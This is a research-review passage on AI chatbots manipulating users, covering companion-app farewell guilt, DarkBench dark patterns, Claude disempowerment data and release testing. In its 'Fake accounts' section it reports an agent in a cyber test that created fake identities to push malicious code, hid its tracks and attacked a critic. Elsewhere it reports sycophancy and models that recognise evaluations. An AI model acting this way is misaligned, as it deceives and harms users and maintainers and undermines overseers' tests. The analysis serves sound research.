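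In three other collections of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell. If users of these five apps said goodbye as often, about 4–9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a farewell.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and the researchers chose the chatbot's reply to that goodbye. When it replied with a neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they sent 0.93, and after "before you go, I want to say one more thing" they sent 3.60. Curiosity seems to explain much of the last result, and enjoyment explains none of it.

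In a later experiment, people read the same lines from a fictional company's chatbot. They found the "one more thing" line more manipulative than a neutral reply, but they were no more inclined to stop using the app. A company that trained its model to maximise time on the app could therefore end up with this tactic without asking for it.

Product design probably explains much of the difference between apps. Five of the six apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they gain from longer use. The sixth, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it produced no manipulative replies in 200 farewells. But the apps differ in many other ways, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' prompts, comes from optimisation or is a side effect of fine-tuning.

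For three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random. If a character's description calls for a jealous lover, a model that refuses to let the user go is following that description. The audit shows that these products use guilt and teasing on people who didn't ask for this, but it is weak evidence that the underlying models do so by default. Sending the same goodbyes to those models without a character would be a better test.

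### Fake accounts in a cyber test

In July 2026, AISI tested how well AI agents (models that carry out many steps with software tools) could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

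The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to the trade publication SC Media, it also used a separate fake account to discredit the person who had warned the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

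The agent had no instructions for or against deceiving anyone. AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

A difficult goal was therefore enough to make the agent act much like a con artist, inventing supporters and attacking the critic. The model may have drawn on accounts of such schemes in its pretraining data, or it may have worked out the plan from general knowledge of how people review code. The incident is consistent with both explanations. Either way, post-training had left the ability in place and didn't reliably prevent its use. The filters AISI turned off are an extra safeguard around the model, so their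 absence may explain why nothing blocked the agent, but not why it chose to deceive people.

The incident is weak evidence of how often this happens. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and only some involved deceiving people. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world.

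### Six dark patterns

A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their own intentions, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models for similar behaviour with 660 prompts in six categories. They gave the models no operator instructions, so the test is closer to measuring the models' own habits than to auditing finished apps. Three other models judged the replies.

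| Category | What the judges looked for | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rewriting or summarising it | 79% | 52% (GPT-4o) | 94% (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash) |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially a misleading one | 77% | 41% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 97% (Llama 3 70B) |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% | 15% (Claude 3 Opus) | 86% (Mistral 7B) |
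| Anthropomorphisation | Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 76% (Mixtral 8x7B) |
| Brand bias | Favouring its developer's products | 29% | 1% (Mistral 7B) | 64% (GPT-4) |
| Sycophancy | Being dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 1% (Claude 3 Opus) | 32% (Mistral 7B) |

The overall average was 48%, but Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviours, so the figure doesn't show how often assistants manipulate people in ordinary conversations. The average also includes harmful generation, where a model typically gives a user what they asked for, and sneaking, where a clumsy summary could look like a dishonest one. Without those two categories, the average falls to about 39%, and user retention accounts for half of that.

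The differences between models are more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented itself as a person in 1% of replies and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 66%, although both presumably learned from a lot of similar web text. Models from the same developer also tended to have similar overall scores. Kran and colleagues suggest that this reflects each company's values and policies. If so, post-training can make some of these habits rare. Shared pretraining data could also contribute to the similarity.

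Their paper describes some models as "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the test can't show that this was deliberate. ChatGPT gets far more praise on the web than Mistral's models do, so GPT-4 could have learned to prefer its maker in pretraining without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current assistants. The benchmark also leaves out the private instructions that commercial chatbots run with.

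### A week of ordinary conversations

The best evidence about everyday use comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. Anthropic both develops Claude and runs Claude.ai, and it has no obvious reason to instruct Claude to mislead its customers. These conversations are therefore closer than the companion apps to a test of whether an assistant manipulates people without being told to.

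The researchers looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation might distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or hand Claude decisions that should reflect the user's own values. They measured potential rather than actual disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or what they do afterwards.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, which was much higher than average, compared with less than 1% for software development. In 0.048% of all conversations, the text showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, it showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that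 Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably underestimates, since people rarely return to a chatbot to report the outcome.

Only part of this is manipulation. When someone repeatedly asks Claude what to say to a partner and copies the answer, they may be giving up too much control, but Claude hasn't necessarily bypassed their reasoning. Reality distortion comes closer to manipulation. In the severe cases, Claude treated coincidences as proof that someone was being stalked, or confirmed that a user was a prophet, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement, followed by precise claims about things nobody could know, while outright invention was rare.

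The users usually asked for this confirmation and then built on it, so Claude seldom pushed them towards a goal of its own. This looks much more like flattery than like the false scarcity in a sales letter. The study didn't count individual persuasion tactics, so it can't show how often Claude used guilt or urgency. Its summaries mention conversations in which Claude gave users psychological manipulation tactics to use on a romantic interest, so Claude evidently still knew such tactics and would sometimes supply them.

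### What users rewarded

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was also true when the user had visibly adopted a false belief, which suggests people didn't realise they had been misled. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values.

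These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, the pattern held across topics, so a tendency to rate conversations about personal life more highly can't fully explain it. The pattern is also consistent with what happened in the GPT-4o update, which also involved thumbs ratings.

Researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best reply to each prompt. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as replies chosen at random would have been.

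This suggests that the preference model would not have amplified or removed the behaviour. In the formula from the first section, a tactic keeps roughly its old share of replies if those replies score no better or worse than the rest, so any habit the model brought to this stage of training would have survived it. The prompts were artificial and chosen to cause trouble, so the result may not hold for ordinary requests.

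The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during the year, especially after May 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out around that time, but the rise was gradual, and the people leaving ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

### Warmth, emphasis and wrong labels

Model judges produced the DarkBench scores and the Claude figures, and they may mistake a friendly or emphatic tone for manipulation. The risk is particularly high in DarkBench, where a judge looking for "a sense of friendship" could flag a kind reply to a lonely user who asks for company, even if the reply contains nothing false. Kran and colleagues had human experts review samples and used three model judges to limit bias. Even so, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the other two judges did.

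The classifier for Claude conversations also made some mistakes. It was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a mild case labelled as moderate would count as agreement.

People are an imperfect standard for checking the judges. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants eleven pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral in each. Participants readily noticed invented authority and invasions of privacy, but often accepted flattery and politeness as normal chatbot behaviour. Some preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or convenient. A judge that flags more flattery than people do could therefore be oversensitive, or could be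 detecting manipulation that people miss.

Warmth can also be harmful. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users seemed vulnerable. In the studies Gausen describes, moderately relationship-seeking models produced stronger attachment than models that sought relationships either more or less strongly.

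One way to handle the objection is to ask whether a reply would still mislead the user if it were written in a flat tone. "Confirmed, your colleagues are following you" is just as misleading in lower case, so the worst Claude examples don't depend on the judge's reaction to capital letters. Many of the DarkBench replies about friendship might not be misleading in a flat tone, so the 77% should get less weight.

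### One in 1,300, many times a day

Sharma and colleagues calculate that even at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second International AI Safety Report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each person had one conversation a week, those systems would together handle at least 100 million a day.

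However, small classifier errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases it found. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any kind, so the count could instead be too low. The 76,000 is therefore a rough estimate, and other companies' assistants may have quite different rates.

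The average also hides who is affected. If severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had one conversation a day for a year would have a

1 − (1 − 0.00076)³⁶⁵ ≈ 24%

chance of at least one. The real figure for most people must be much lower, because the cases cluster in personal conversations and among people in distress. A programmer might never meet one, while somebody who discusses a frightening suspicion with Claude every night might meet several. For a developer or regulator, that makes the rate among vulnerable users more useful than the average.

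An assistant that misled users a hundred times less often than its base model would still produce many cases at this scale, so the large total doesn't show whether fine-tuning worked. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to compare the assistant's rate with that of an earlier version of the same model in the same conversations.

### What companies test before release

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. This variant did better than Claude Opus 5 but not quite as well as Claude Mythos 5.1. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about influence operations worse than Opus 5 did, and handled mental health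 conversations about equally well.

The campaign test measures ability with much of the safety training removed, which outsiders usually can't do. But because the model is told to run the campaign, the test can't show whether Claude manipulates its own users unasked. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines Anthropic's newest card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which reports another test of influence campaigns and has separate sections on honesty and self-serving bias.

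OpenAI mainly tests whether its models are honest about their own work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for deceiving users about code and about a broken search tool, along with simulated conversations about mental health, but none of its sections on safety, health or alignment is devoted to persuasion or manipulation. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities in the tracked categories of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. A model could pass the honesty tests and still manipulate users, for example by making a lonely user feel guilty for leaving.

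In the DeepMind study, researchers measured manipulation more directly, but they gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, so its 8.8% cue rate also doesn't measure how often it manipulates people without being asked.

Another weakness of tests before release is that models increasingly recognise them. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a choice, in 43% of its automated audit transcripts. Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, its manipulation score will be too low.

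Real conversations largely avoid this problem. Anthropic has shown that it can classify them in bulk, and other developers could do the same with their own products. They could measure a released assistant's habits much more directly by labelling specific tactics, such as guilt, false urgency and flattery, and reporting separately the conversations in which no operator or user had asked for persuasion.
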